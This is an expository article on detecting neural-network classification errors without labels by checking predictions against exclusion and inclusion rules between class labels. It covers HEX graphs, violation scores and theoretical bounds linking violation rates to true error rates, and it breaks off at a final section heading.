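# Checking neural-network predictions against exclusion and inclusion rules between class labels

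## Exclusion and inclusion rules, and what counts as a violation

Class labels are related by logical rules that hold for every input. For example, no animal is both a cat and a dog, and every husky is a dog. When a neural network's answers about one object break one of these rules, at least one of the answers is wrong, and an observer can tell this without knowing the right answer. The check is useful mainly because people have to supply correct labels, and a classifier in daily use receives far more inputs than anyone will ever label.

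An *inclusion rule* (also called "subsumption" in the literature) requires that anything with the subclass label also has the superclass label. An *exclusion rule* states that two labels cannot both be true of the same object. Suppose a network makes a separate prediction for each label and predicts that the animal in a photograph is a husky, is not a dog, and is a cat. These predictions violate the inclusion rule that every husky is a dog. They do not directly violate the exclusion rule between dog and cat, because the network did not predict dog. But the two rules together imply that a husky cannot be a cat, and predicting both labels violates that implied exclusion.

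The three answers cannot all be right. If the animal is a husky, then "dog: no" is wrong, and if it is not, then "husky: yes" is wrong.

### The HEX graph and its legal labellings

*Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Hierarchy and Exclusion graph, or HEX graph, a compact way to write such rules down. The graph has one node per label, with value 1 for yes or 0 for no, and two kinds of edge. A hierarchy edge runs from a superclass to a subclass, such as from dog to husky, and forbids labeling something a husky but not a dog (dog 0, husky 1). An exclusion edge has no direction, and one between dog and cat forbids labeling something as both (dog 1, cat 1).

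Two labels *overlap* if there is no edge between them, drawn or implied. Each can then be on or off whatever the value of the other. Husky and puppy overlap, since some huskies are puppies and some are not. If we treat each label as the set of objects it is true of, inclusion, exclusion and overlap cover every case, because two different sets are either nested, disjoint or partly overlapping. *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models* (2015), a follow-up, shows that each edge allows three of the four possible pairs of values, while overlapping labels such as "carnivore" and "yellow" allow all four.

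A *legal labelling* is a set of yes-or-no answers, one per label, that breaks none of the rules. A *violation* is a prediction whose answers do not form a legal labelling.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the graph with four labels: dog, husky, puppy and cat. Hierarchy edges run from dog to husky and from dog to puppy, and an exclusion edge joins dog and cat. Six of the 16 possible combinations are legal. If dog is off, husky and puppy must also be off, but cat can be on or off, which gives two labellings. If dog is on, cat must be off, but husky and puppy can each be on or off, which gives four more.

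| Dog | Husky | Puppy | Cat | What the object is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither a dog nor a cat |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | a cat |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | an adult dog of another breed |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | an adult husky |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a puppy of another breed |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | a husky puppy |

The other ten combinations are violations. Answering "no" for every label is legal in every HEX graph, because breaking either kind of rule takes at least one "yes".

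The graph has no edge between husky and cat, yet no row of the table has both switched on, because any class that excludes dog also excludes everything below dog. Likewise, if animal includes dog and dog includes husky, then animal includes husky. Deng and colleagues call such implied edges redundant, since adding or removing them leaves the set of legal labellings unchanged. Writing out the implied rules therefore doesn't change whether a prediction is legal, but it can change the number of rules the prediction breaks, which matters for scoring.

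Rules can also contradict each other. In WordNet, the English dictionary database from which many image label sets take their hierarchy, "dog" sits under both "canine" and "domestic animal". If someone added an exclusion edge between those two, no legal labelling could include "dog", because "dog" requires both superclasses and the new edge forbids having both. Deng and colleagues call such a label "dead". Every correct "yes" to a dead label would count as a violation.

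Their test for consistency doesn't require listing labellings. For each label, it checks whether there is an exclusion edge within the set containing that label and all its superclasses. If no label's set contains one, the rules are consistent. The proof uses a labelling in which only a given label and its superclasses are on. This breaks no inclusion rule, because every superclass of an active label is on, and no exclusion rule, because the set contains no exclusion edge. So each label can be on in some legal labelling, and the all-off labelling shows that it can also be off.

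The graph's definition also bans cycles of hierarchy edges. *Creating Training Sets via Weak Indirect Supervision* (2021) gives an example in which husky includes Canidae (the dog family), Canidae includes dog, and dog includes husky, so each class would have to be larger than itself.

The number of legal labellings depends on how much the labels overlap. The most restrictive case is a tree in which siblings exclude each other, where the number of legal labellings is the number of labels plus one. If two labels are on and neither is above the other, the inclusion rules require all their superclasses to be on too. Two siblings just below their closest shared superclass are then both on, which violates an exclusion rule. The active labels in a legal labelling must therefore form a single path from the root down to some lowest label. There is one such path for each label, and the labelling with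 every label off is also legal. For example, a tree with animal at the top, dog and cat below it, and husky and beagle below dog has five labels and 32 possible combinations, of which six are legal.

The legal share is even smaller in realistic label sets. The system in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) labelled photographs of primates by choosing one of 16 species and giving seven yes-or-no answers for groups such as "ape" and "lesser ape", which makes 2,048 possible outputs. Only 16 of these are legal, because each species fixes all seven group answers.

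Network errors are not random draws from the possible outputs, so a small legal share does not mean that most errors produce violations. If a network predicts yes for cat and no for every other label when shown an adult husky, it gets three labels wrong but breaks no rule. This is a *consistent error*, a wrong prediction that breaks no rule and so passes the check.

### Counting violations over many inputs

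In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) distinguish incorrect predictions from inconsistent ones. A prediction is *incorrect* if it disagrees with the truth, and predictions are *inconsistent* if they break a known rule. The *true error rate* is the share of inputs with at least one wrong label prediction, and the *violation rate* is the share whose predictions break a rule. Computing the true error rate requires the correct labels, but the violation rate can be computed from the predictions and rules alone.

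A network can have a low violation rate because it rarely predicts that a label applies. Li and colleagues therefore also report a conditional rate, which divides by the number of inputs on which the "if" part of some rule applies. Suppose a network labels 50 of 1,000 photographs as husky but fails to label 10 of those 50 as dog. Counting only the rule that a husky is a dog, the violation rate is 1 per cent (10 of 1,000) and the conditional rate is 20 per cent (10 of 50). A "consistency" figure in this literature could use either denominator, so readers have to check which.

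### Which systems can break a rule

A system can break a rule only if it gives more than one answer about the same object and nothing in its design forces those answers to follow the rule. The simplest example is a *multi-label classifier*, which answers yes or no for each label separately, so it can assign several labels at once. Each label gets its own probability between 0 and 1, so the classifier can give husky 0.9 and dog 0.2, even though every husky is a dog.

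Separate classifiers for separate labels behave in the same way. Kirchheim and colleagues preferred one network per concept over a single network with several outputs because they suspected that shared layers would make the errors correlated. If two networks make matching errors, the check finds no contradiction between their predictions. Kirchheim and colleagues also note that a single classifier could be used for each level of the hierarchy instead. This would build the exclusions within a level into the system, though the levels could still contradict each other.

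Vision-language models, which answer questions in words about an image, can break these rules when they are asked a separate question for each level of a taxonomy. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) shows a photograph of toyon, a shrub, for which a model can name the species correctly and still pick the wrong order, family or genus. *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) describes models that recognise an animal as an anemone fish but not as a vertebrate. Both papers use questions with four options, and the model always names a single class in each answer. The violation is therefore between answers to different questions, as when the model chooses a family that the species does not belong to.

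A *softmax classifier*, by contrast, produces probabilities that sum to one and picks a single winning label. The candidates usually all exclude one another, like the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge, a long-running image recognition benchmark. If "husky" wins, the hierarchy implies that dog is yes and cat is no. This labelling is legal whether or not the animal is a husky, so every error is consistent with the rules and the check will never flag one. Even if the candidates include both "dog" and "husky", a win for "husky" can sensibly be read as "husky, and everything above it". Deng and colleagues place the two designs at opposite ends of their scheme. Softmax corresponds to a HEX graph with an exclusion edge between every pair of labels, except that the graph also allows a "none of the above" state, while independent yes-or-no outputs correspond to a graph with no edges.

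A system that shows its users only one label can still be checked against the rules. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that report one of the main classes and also compute hidden predictions for auxiliary classes, which can be used to test the rules. The drawback is that the network has to learn the auxiliary classes too.

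### From rules to a violation score

A yes-or-no verdict throws information away. Dog at 0.49 and dog at 0.01 both become "no", though the latter clashes far more sharply with a confident "husky". A *violation score* is a number that measures how strongly a set of predicted probabilities breaks the rules. The most common version multiplies. Flügel, Glauer and colleagues (2024), in *A fuzzy loss for ontology classification*, who sort molecules into chemical classes, use these two forms, given here with the animal labels:

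- exclusion: p(cat) · p(dog)
- inclusion: p(husky) · (1 − p(dog))

Either product is large only when both its factors are large, meaning the network's outputs clearly favour the forbidden combination. If cat is at 0.9, the exclusion term is 0.72 when dog is at 0.8 and 0.09 when dog is at 0.1. The total for several rules is the sum of their terms, and Melacci and colleagues also allow a weight for each rule.

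The table works through four photographs. The verdict comes from counting every probability above 0.5 as a "yes".

| Photograph | p(husky) | p(dog) | p(cat) | Verdict | Inclusion term | Exclusion term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the opening example | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | violation | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| B: confident and legal | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | legal | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
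| C: hesitant | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | legal | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| D: a narrow clash | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | violation | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

A and B get the scores one would hope for, but C and D do not. C is legal but scores higher than D, which is a violation, so any threshold that catches D also catches C. For a single rule, a prediction whose product is above 0.5 is always judged a violation, and one whose product is 0.25 or less never is. A prediction with a product between those values may or may not be a violation.

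The product p(cat) · p(dog) is a flawed measure of violation because it partly measures the network's uncertainty. It would be the probability that both labels are true if the labels were independent, but the rule makes them dependent, as Flügel and colleagues point out about the probabilistic reading. A network that rules out everything except cat and dog, but cannot distinguish between them, may properly assign 0.5 to each. The product is then 0.25, even though these predictions do not contradict the rule.

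The Łukasiewicz form, which both Li, Gupta and colleagues and Flügel and colleagues present alongside the product, avoids this. It scores exclusion as the amount by which p(cat) + p(dog) exceeds 1, and inclusion as the amount by which p(husky) exceeds p(dog), with a score of zero if there is no excess. Probabilities that respect the rules never produce an excess. Deng and colleagues note that in their model, which builds the HEX graph into the classifier, dog is always likelier than husky, and dog and cat never add to more than 1. On the four photographs, the Łukasiewicz form gives 0.70, 0, 0 and 0.20, which puts C and D in the right order. Flügel and colleagues' reasons for favouring the product concern training, where they found the Łukasiewicz version unstable, and do not bear on its use for checking a finished network.

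The total depends on which inherited rules are written out, so sums from different rule lists are not comparable. The predictions for photograph A also break the inherited exclusion between husky and cat, with a product of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Adding that term raises the total from 0.88 to 1.60, although neither the predictions nor the legal labellings have changed. Flügel and colleagues include all inherited rules, which gives them 19,308 inclusion terms and 31,416 exclusion terms for 997 labels.

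A threshold turns each predicted probability into a yes or a no. It need not be 0.5, and changing it can create a violation. If husky has probability 0.4 and dog has 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 gives "no" for both, which is legal. A threshold of 0.35 gives "yes" for husky and "no" for dog, which breaks the rule that every husky is a dog. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) distinguishes a "logical violation", which concerns the predicted classes, from a "constraint violation", which concerns the outputs before thresholding. If p(dog) is at least as high as p(husky), no threshold applied to both classes can break the inclusion rule.

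The other threshold is the violation score above which the check flags an input. Melacci and colleagues set it on validation data (examples held back from training) so that the check would reject at most about 10 per cent of them. If the threshold is too low, the check rejects everything except strongly coherent predictions, and if it is too high, the check rejects nothing. Choosing a threshold this way means deciding how many false alarms to tolerate, so the share of inputs above it is not a violation rate. Photograph C could score above it with every label right. Only the yes-or-no verdict guarantees that something is wrong. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, grade inputs in another way, using weighted rules to assign each one a probability.

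### Why a network breaks rules that its training data obey

The labels in a training set normally form legal labellings, so a network that reproduced them perfectly would break no rules on that data. *Failed generalisation* means errors that a network makes on new inputs because what it learned in training does not carry over to them. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those the network was trained on. Kirchheim and colleagues define it as an input whose probability density under the process that generated the training data is below some cut-off. The two ideas are related but separate, since a network can misclassify an ordinary photograph and correctly classify an unusual one.

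Violations may be more common on inputs unlike the training data. Melacci and colleagues explain that even when a network is penalized for breaking rules during training, the penalty applies only to the training data, and nothing guarantees that the rules hold elsewhere. Far from that data, the husky and dog outputs may stop agreeing. But the outputs may also keep obeying the rules there, so that errors produce no violation. Melacci and colleagues call such outputs strongly *paired*, and they concede that it is hard to know before training whether a network will have them.

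Flügel and colleagues' results are mixed on whether a network breaks more rules on unfamiliar data. When a network trained with no penalty for broken rules assigned a subclass, it left out the superclass in 0.31 per cent of cases on familiar kinds of molecule and 0.67 per cent on hazardous chemicals from another database. But these are averages over three training runs, and in one run the rate was lower on the hazardous chemicals than on the familiar molecules (0.15 against 0.29 per cent). Violations of exclusion rules fell from an average of 171 on the familiar molecules to 4 on the hazardous chemicals, even though the network had about ten times as many chances to break these rules on the hazardous chemicals.

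A violation shows that at least one label is wrong, but not which one. In the opening example, if the animal is a cat, only the answer for "husky" is wrong. If it is a husky, the answers for "dog" and "cat" are both wrong, and if it is a beagle, all three are wrong. The legal labelling that needs the fewest changes is "cat", but the rules don't imply that it is the most likely to be correct.

A violation also doesn't reveal whether the input was out-of-distribution or the network made an ordinary mistake. Kirchheim and colleagues ran their check on German traffic signs, using separate networks for a sign's type, colour and shape. One flagged image was not a traffic sign. The type network classified it as a "priority road" sign with 100 per cent confidence, but the colour network predicted red, and priority road signs are yellow. Another flagged image was a real, partly hidden sign that the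 type network misclassified as "keep right" with 96 per cent confidence, although the colour and shape networks classified it correctly.

A violation can also come from a wrong rule, even when the network's predictions are correct. WordNet lists "child", "male" and "female" side by side under "person", so a rule that siblings in the hierarchy exclude each other is violated whenever the network correctly labels a girl as both "child" and "female".

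## What a violation rate proves about the error rate

If the rules are true, a network's violation rate is never higher than its true error rate. The correct labels for every input satisfy the rules, so a prediction that violates a rule must have at least one wrong label and is therefore an error.

Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013), in *Exploiting Ontology Structures and Unlabeled Data for Learning*, start from this bound and look for one in the other direction, so that few violations would also mean few errors. They call the violation rate the "unlabeled error rate". They wanted to explain how NELL, a program that learned categories such as "person" and "company" from web pages, could improve with hardly any labelled examples. Their theorems also apply to a network that is already trained, although some of the conditions are then harder to confirm.

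### What the lower bound needs

The lower bound requires no assumptions about the network or how its errors arise. If 178 of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs produce violations, the network gave at least 178 of the 1,000 a wrong label. Allowing for sampling error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the violation rate in the whole stream of inputs they came from is about 15.4 to 20.2 per cent.

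The bound depends on how often the rules fail. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) defines the noise rate of a rule as the share of inputs whose correct label breaks it. When a prediction breaks a rule, either the prediction is wrong or the rule fails for that input, so the error rate is at least the violation rate minus the noise rate. If the rules fail for 5 per cent of inputs, a violation rate of 17.8 per cent proves an error rate of at least 12.8 per cent.

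Without further assumptions, the violation rate is the best available lower bound on the error rate, and there is no useful upper bound. Someone who has only the predictions and the rules can't rule out that every legal prediction is correct, in which case the error rate equals the violation rate. They also can't rule out an error rate of 100 per cent, because for each legal prediction, some other legal labelling might be the truth.

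A classifier can avoid violations and still make many errors. If a third of the inputs are cats, a classifier that answers only "cat" for every input has an error rate of 67 per cent, yet it never breaks an exclusion rule. Answering "no" to every label is also legal in every HEX graph, and training can push a network towards this behaviour. As *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains, a network can satisfy a rule "if P then Q" by always denying P, so it can satisfy "every husky is a dog" by never answering "husky".

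Balcan and colleagues handle such classifiers by also checking how often each label is predicted, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If a classifier always answers "cat" but only some of the inputs are known to be cats, some of its predictions are wrong even though they break no rule.

### When exactly one label is true

The strongest result applies when each input belongs to exactly one class. This condition is stricter than exclusion rules alone, because predicting "no" for every label also counts as a violation.

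In the model of Balcan and colleagues, each label has its own yes-or-no classifier, called a detector here, which uses its own features of the object. They give the example of medical diagnosis, where different diseases often have different tests. A detector's mistake is either a *miss*, which is a "no" when its label is true, or a *false positive*, which is a "yes" when its label is false.

Their Theorem 2 assumes that no class is true of more than a third of the inputs, that no detector answers "yes" on more than a third of them, and that the detectors are independent given the true label. Under these assumptions, the violation rate is at least half the true error rate. Since the error rate is also at least the violation rate, it lies between the violation rate and twice the violation rate.

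Independence here means that, once the true class is fixed, a mistake by one detector doesn't change the probability of a mistake by another. It also means that a detector's false-positive rate is the same whichever other class is true, so the cat detector is as likely to give a false positive on a dog as on a bird.

The proof works by limiting the share of errors that are consistent with the rules. Under the exactly-one rule, a wrong prediction is consistent only if the correct class's detector misses and exactly one other detector gives a false positive.

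The frequency conditions limit the false-positive rate. A detector outputs "yes" on at most a third of all inputs, and its class is absent from at least two thirds of all inputs. Even if every "yes" were wrong, the false-positive rate would be at most 1/3 divided by 2/3, which is 1/2.

For inputs of one true class, let m be the miss rate of the correct detector and s the probability that exactly one of the other detectors gives a false positive. By independence, the rate of consistent errors is m · s. Every miss is an error, so the total error rate is at least m. Consistent errors therefore make up at most a fraction s of all errors.

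We still need to show that s is at most 1/2. If we hold all but one of the false-positive rates fixed, s is a linear function of the remaining one, so s reaches its maximum when every rate is at an endpoint of its range, 0 or 1/2. If n of the rates are 1/2 and the rest are 0, s equals n/2ⁿ. This is 1/2 for n = 1 and n = 2, 3/8 for n = 3, and less for any larger n. So at most half the errors in each class are consistent, and the rest are violations.

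This version takes one class at a time, whereas Balcan and colleagues put all the classes into a single ratio. They state that the ratio rises with every detector's miss rate, but it can fall. Suppose three classes are equally common, two detectors never answer "yes", and the third has a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. Raising the third detector's miss rate from 40 to 100 per cent then lowers the ratio from 1/6 to 2/15. Their theorem still holds, by the class-by-class argument.

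The factor of two cannot be improved. Suppose three classes are equally common, and each detector always misses its own class and outputs "yes" for half of the other inputs. Then each detector outputs "yes" a third of the time, every prediction is wrong, and exactly half of the predictions are violations.

The theorem also needs at least three classes, which the limit of one third guarantees. If the only classes were cats and dogs, and both were equally common, a pair of perfectly inverted detectors would call every cat a dog and every dog a cat, so every prediction would be wrong but none would be a violation.

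An earlier theorem, in *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009), concerns constraints between two tasks. Its proof bounds the chance that an output is wrong given that it satisfies the constraints, and this bound is small only if outputs rarely satisfy the constraints.

### An example with three classes

Suppose cats, dogs and birds are equally common and every input is one of the three. Each detector misses 10 per cent of its own class and gives a false positive on 5 per cent of the others, and the detectors' errors are independent given the label. Each detector then outputs "yes" on exactly a third of the inputs (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3), so the example only just meets the conditions of Theorem 2.

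| Correct detector | Wrong detectors answering "yes" | Share of inputs | "Exactly one" | "At most one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | none | 81.225% | correct | correct |
| yes | one or two | 8.775% | violation | violation |
| no | none | 9.025% | violation | consistent error |
| no | one | 0.950% | consistent error | consistent error |
| no | two | 0.025% | violation | violation |

The true error rate is 18.8 per cent. The violation rate under "exactly one" is 17.8 per cent, so the check catches about 95 per cent of the errors. Someone without labels who trusted the theorem's conditions would place the error rate between 17.8 and 35.7 per cent.

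Under "at most one", the violation rate is only 8.8 per cent, although the predictions and the error rate are unchanged. This rule allows the answer "none of these", which is what a lone miss leaves, and lone misses are almost half of all errors.

### When an input may belong to no class

Exclusion rules alone give the "at most one" case, in which an input may belong to one class or none. Many applications need this case because some photographs show none of the listed classes. Theorem 4 of Balcan and colleagues covers it, but with a weaker guarantee and stricter conditions. At least four fifths of the inputs must belong to some class, no class may account for more than a fifth, and the detectors must again be independent given the label.

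The classifier's predicted frequencies must also stay close to these limits. If its error rate is at least ε, it answers "none" at most ε/20 more often than "none" is correct, and it predicts each class on at most 1/5 + ε/20 of the inputs, then its violation rate is at least some constant times ε².

The limit on "none" answers makes misses detectable. Misses increase the number of "none" answers, and only false positives can bring that number back down. So a classifier with an error rate of ε that stays within the limit must have false-positive rates that add up to at least ε/4. Some of these false positives will fall on inputs where another detector also answers "yes", which is a violation. The proof has two cases. If every detector has less than a sixth of the total false-positive rate, the detectors can be divided into three groups, each with a substantial share of that total. When the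 true class is in one group, the other two can each produce a false positive independently. The chance that both do is a product of two small numbers, which is where the square comes from. If one detector has at least a sixth of the total, the violations counted also include inputs where its false positive meets a correct "yes" from another detector. If such violations were rare, the other detectors would hardly ever answer "yes". Then either this one detector would answer "yes" on most inputs or there would be too many "none" answers, and both would break the frequency limits.

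The guaranteed violation rate is far below the actual one. With four equally common classes and the same detector error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the formula in the proof guarantees only about six violations per million inputs, while the actual violation rate is 12.9 per cent. Most of the gap comes from the formula's constant, 1/6,000, which must hold for every classifier that meets the conditions. The square in the formula widens the gap further, because most violations in a fairly accurate classifier combine a false positive with a correct "yes", and their number falls only in proportion to the false-positive rates. In the three-class example, such combinations account for 8.775 percentage points of the 8.8 per cent violation rate.

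The condition on "none" answers is a bigger obstacle than the constant when checking a deployed network, because it requires knowing how many inputs really belong to no class. If a wildlife camera's network starts answering "none" more often, it may be impossible to tell from the unlabelled predictions whether more photographs are empty or fog is making the network miss animals.

### General graphs of exclusion and inclusion rules

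Balcan and colleagues extend the theory to any graph of exclusion and inclusion rules that meets four conditions:

1. Every label is true of at least a share α of the inputs and false of at least a share α.
2. Every label appears in at least one rule.
3. For every rule, each of the three combinations it allows occurs on at least a share α₂ of the inputs. For "every husky is a dog", this means that there must be enough huskies, enough other dogs and enough non-dogs. Otherwise the two labels would be nearly synonyms or nearly opposites.
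4. The detectors are only weakly dependent. Take two labels joined by a rule, and fix the true values of both and the answer of one detector. The probability of any answer from the other detector must still be at least λ times what it would be given only its own label's true value. The number λ must be above zero, and λ = 1 corresponds to independence.

A classifier could still avoid violations by rarely giving the answers that the rules restrict. A measure called *tightness* detects this by adding up how often the classifier gives those answers. For a label that has an exclusion rule or a superclass, the rules restrict "yes", so the measure adds the share of inputs on which the classifier answers "yes". For a label that appears in the rules only as a superclass, the rules restrict "no", so the measure adds the share of "no" answers. In a graph with only exclusion rules, a classifier that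 answers "no" for every label has a tightness of zero.

Theorem 7 applies to classifiers that predict every label on between α and 1 − α of the inputs. If such a classifier has an error rate of at least ε, then its violation rate is at least α · α₂ · λ² · ε / (4L), where L is the number of labels, or its tightness is at least ε/2 below that of the correct labelling, or both. A learner can therefore look for the tightest classifier that breaks no rules on a large unlabelled sample.

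In the three-class example with exclusion rules only, α and α₂ are both 1/3 and λ is 1. The detectors output "yes" as often as the labels are true, so their tightness equals that of the correct labelling, and the first alternative must hold. It guarantees a violation rate of at least 0.17 per cent, and the actual rate is 8.8 per cent.

The theorem is more useful for choosing a classifier than for checking one. A learner can compare the tightness of many candidates without knowing the correct value. Someone with a single finished network can compute its tightness but needs the true class frequencies to judge whether that value is too low. Measuring λ also requires correct labels.

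### Errors that swap one label for another

The three-class example could have the same error rate of 18.8 per cent with a violation rate of zero. This happens if every error is a swap, in which the correct detector outputs "no" and exactly one wrong detector outputs "yes". Every prediction then contains a single "yes", which satisfies both "exactly one" and "at most one". If the swaps are spread evenly over the classes, each class is still predicted a third of the time, so the predicted frequencies do not reveal the errors either.

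The accuracy of each detector doesn't determine the error rate or the violation rate. A network that makes clean swaps on 10 per cent of inputs, spread evenly, has detectors that miss 10 per cent of their own class and give false positives on 5 per cent of the others. These rates are the same as in the original example, but because the mistakes combine differently, the error rate is 10 per cent instead of 18.8 and the violation rate is zero instead of 17.8 per cent.

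Clean swaps also make the weak-dependence condition useless. The dog detector never gives a false positive on a cat photograph when the cat detector correctly detects the cat, even though it gives false positives on other photographs. This makes λ zero, so Theorem 7 no longer provides a guarantee.

A network can also swap labels systematically. Suppose cats, dogs and birds are equally common, and the network calls every cat a dog, every dog a bird and every bird a cat. It is always wrong but never breaks a rule, and it predicts each class a third of the time. Its outputs meet the usual condition of being independent given the true class, because the true class determines all of them. They violate the second part of Balcan and colleagues' assumption, because whether the dog detector gives a false positive depends entirely on whether the animal is a cat or a bird.

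*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces such swaps to symmetries in the rules. In one of its examples, a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two as well. Eight one-to-one assignments of digits to outputs satisfy both rules, but only one is intended. In the graph of dog, husky, puppy and cat, exchanging the names "husky" and "puppy" likewise leaves the set of legal labellings unchanged, so checking the rules would never reveal that a network always swaps the two.

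A few correct labels can remove this kind of ambiguity. In the digit example, fixing the value of one output reduces the eight assignments to two. Takemura and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically in favourable cases, but in the worst case every ambiguous output has to be labelled. Labelling works because a systematic swap is the same on every input. Checking a network that swaps labels only occasionally would require a labelled test set, which the check was meant to avoid.

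### Independence in networks with shared features

Most modern multi-label networks use the same features for every label. In a typical design, described by Park (2026) in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, an encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final layer computes every label's score from that list. If an unusual dog produces numbers that are typical of cats, those numbers both lower the dog score and raise the cat score, so the network predicts cat instead of dog rather than both.

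Shared features do not always hide errors. If the same unusual dog produced numbers halfway between the two classes, both detectors might output "yes" and violate the exclusion rule. Exclusion rules catch fewer errors when false positives tend to come with misses, and inclusion rules catch fewer when a false "husky" tends to come with a false "dog".

Park's experiments show how strong the dependence can be. They use concept bottleneck models, which first predict attributes such as wing colour, then predict the class from those attributes alone. The standard version treats the attributes as independent given the image, while Park's version lets them depend on one another. On bird photographs with 112 attributes, the two versions have similar accuracy per attribute, at 95.2 and 96.1 per cent. But the average negative log-likelihood of the complete list of attributes, for which lower is better,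 is 16.5 for the standard version and 1.2 for Park's. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct list rises from about 7 in 100 million to about 30 per cent.

The effect of corrections also suggests that the attributes depend on one another. When a user corrects five attributes, starting with the most uncertain, the accuracy of the species prediction reaches 96.9 per cent in Park's model and 76.8 per cent in a standard one. If the attributes were independent given the image, correcting one would give no information about the others. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, had already replaced the independence assumption with learned correlations between the attributes. The dependence may be unusually strong in this dataset, because all birds of the same species have the same attribute labels. A network that mistakes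 one species for another will tend to get every attribute on which they differ wrong at once, so its predictions satisfy the rules but describe the wrong species.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) proves that when concepts are highly correlated, a detector for one concept can have a low error rate while relying only on features of another. For example, if most of the red fruit in the training data is round, the "circular fruit" detector can respond to redness instead of shape. It will then agree with the "red fruit" detector even on a red banana.

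The second part of the independence assumption, that false positives do not depend on which other class is true, also fails. In *Multi-Class vs. Multi-Label BERT for CVE-to-CWE Mapping*, Kelm, Bockermann and Frochte (2026) trained three language models to sort reports of software vulnerabilities into types of weakness. With 25 types, the models assigned 28 to 30 per cent of the reports of one type to its subtype. The five most common confusions were all between related types. The three models' patterns of confusion were nearly the same, with correlations above 0.92. These classifiers choose a single type, so the figures show which classes get confused but not how often a multi-label version would break a rule. Most confusions by image classifiers also fall within groups of similar classes, according to *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017).

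Inclusion rules are especially poor at detecting confusions between closely related classes. If a network picks the wrong species from the correct genus, and also predicts that genus correctly, it breaks no inclusion rule. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares two networks that identify diatoms, a kind of microscopic alga. Each got the species wrong on 67 of 219 test images. The network trained on the whole hierarchy chose a species from the correct genus in 62 of its 67 errors (92.5 per cent), and the one trained on species alone did so in 45 (67.2 per cent). The hierarchical network's errors were less serious, but the check can miss more of them.

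Using a separate network for each label, which Kirchheim and colleagues preferred for this reason, should reduce the dependence, but the networks can still make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how the errors of different language models coincide when they judge the same claims. The study used probes, which are simple classifiers, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. These models all answered the same question, whereas a cat detector and a dog detector answer different ones, so the figures only suggest how much dependence might remain.

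In some settings, testing for independent errors doesn't require ground-truth labels. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses four classifiers that all answer the same question. It estimates their accuracy from each group of three and conjectures that the estimates agree only when the errors are nearly independent. This test needs several answers to each question, which a network with one detector per label doesn't provide.

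### Later theory without independence

Balcan and colleagues posed the open problem of weakening their independence conditions further. Two later papers do not assume such conditions, but neither gives a useful upper limit on the error rate from violations alone.

Wang and colleagues study a learner that minimises the error rate plus a weight ρ times the violation rate. They measure these rates by the probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels and forbidden labels, respectively. They prove that the chosen classifier can have a higher error rate than the most accurate one available, even if the rules are always true. The increase can be up to ρ times the difference between the most accurate classifier's violation rate and the lowest possible violation rate.

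For example, suppose classifier A has an error rate of 5 per cent and all its errors violate the rules, while classifier B has an error rate of 8 per cent and all its errors are consistent with the rules. For any ρ above 0.6, the learner chooses B because it breaks no rules, even though it is wrong more often. Ranking trained networks by their violation rates can lead to the same mistake.

Gorbett and colleagues study pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". This is the exactly-one rule with two labels. A model that accepts both claims contradicts itself and is wrong about one of them. A model that accepts only the false claim satisfies the rule but is wrong about both, which they call a "flip". They measure how often two models both accept the false claim and call this rate "false agreement".

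The rate of false agreement provably lies between two quantities that can be counted without labels. The lower bound is the share of pairs on which both models accept both claims. The upper bound is the share on which both models accept at least one claim in common. As with a single network, neither bound can be tightened without further assumptions, because swapping which claim is true turns a shared correct answer into a shared flip without changing the models' verdicts.

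In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, the upper limit was too high to be useful. For the models' text answers, its median was between 71 and 94 per cent depending on the dataset, while the actual rate of false agreement was between 2 and 33 per cent. The lower limit reflected a varying share of the errors. Contradictions accounted for 30 to 78 per cent of the false agreements in the text answers, after adjustment for a bias towards "yes", and 5 to 77 per cent in the probes. On three of the datasets, 23 to 73 per cent of the probes' false agreements were shared flips. The probes had been trained on both claims in each pair, which pushed them towards consistent answers. The researchers point out that the lower limit for such a system can approach zero however many errors the system makes.

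## Estimating classifier accuracy from unlabelled text

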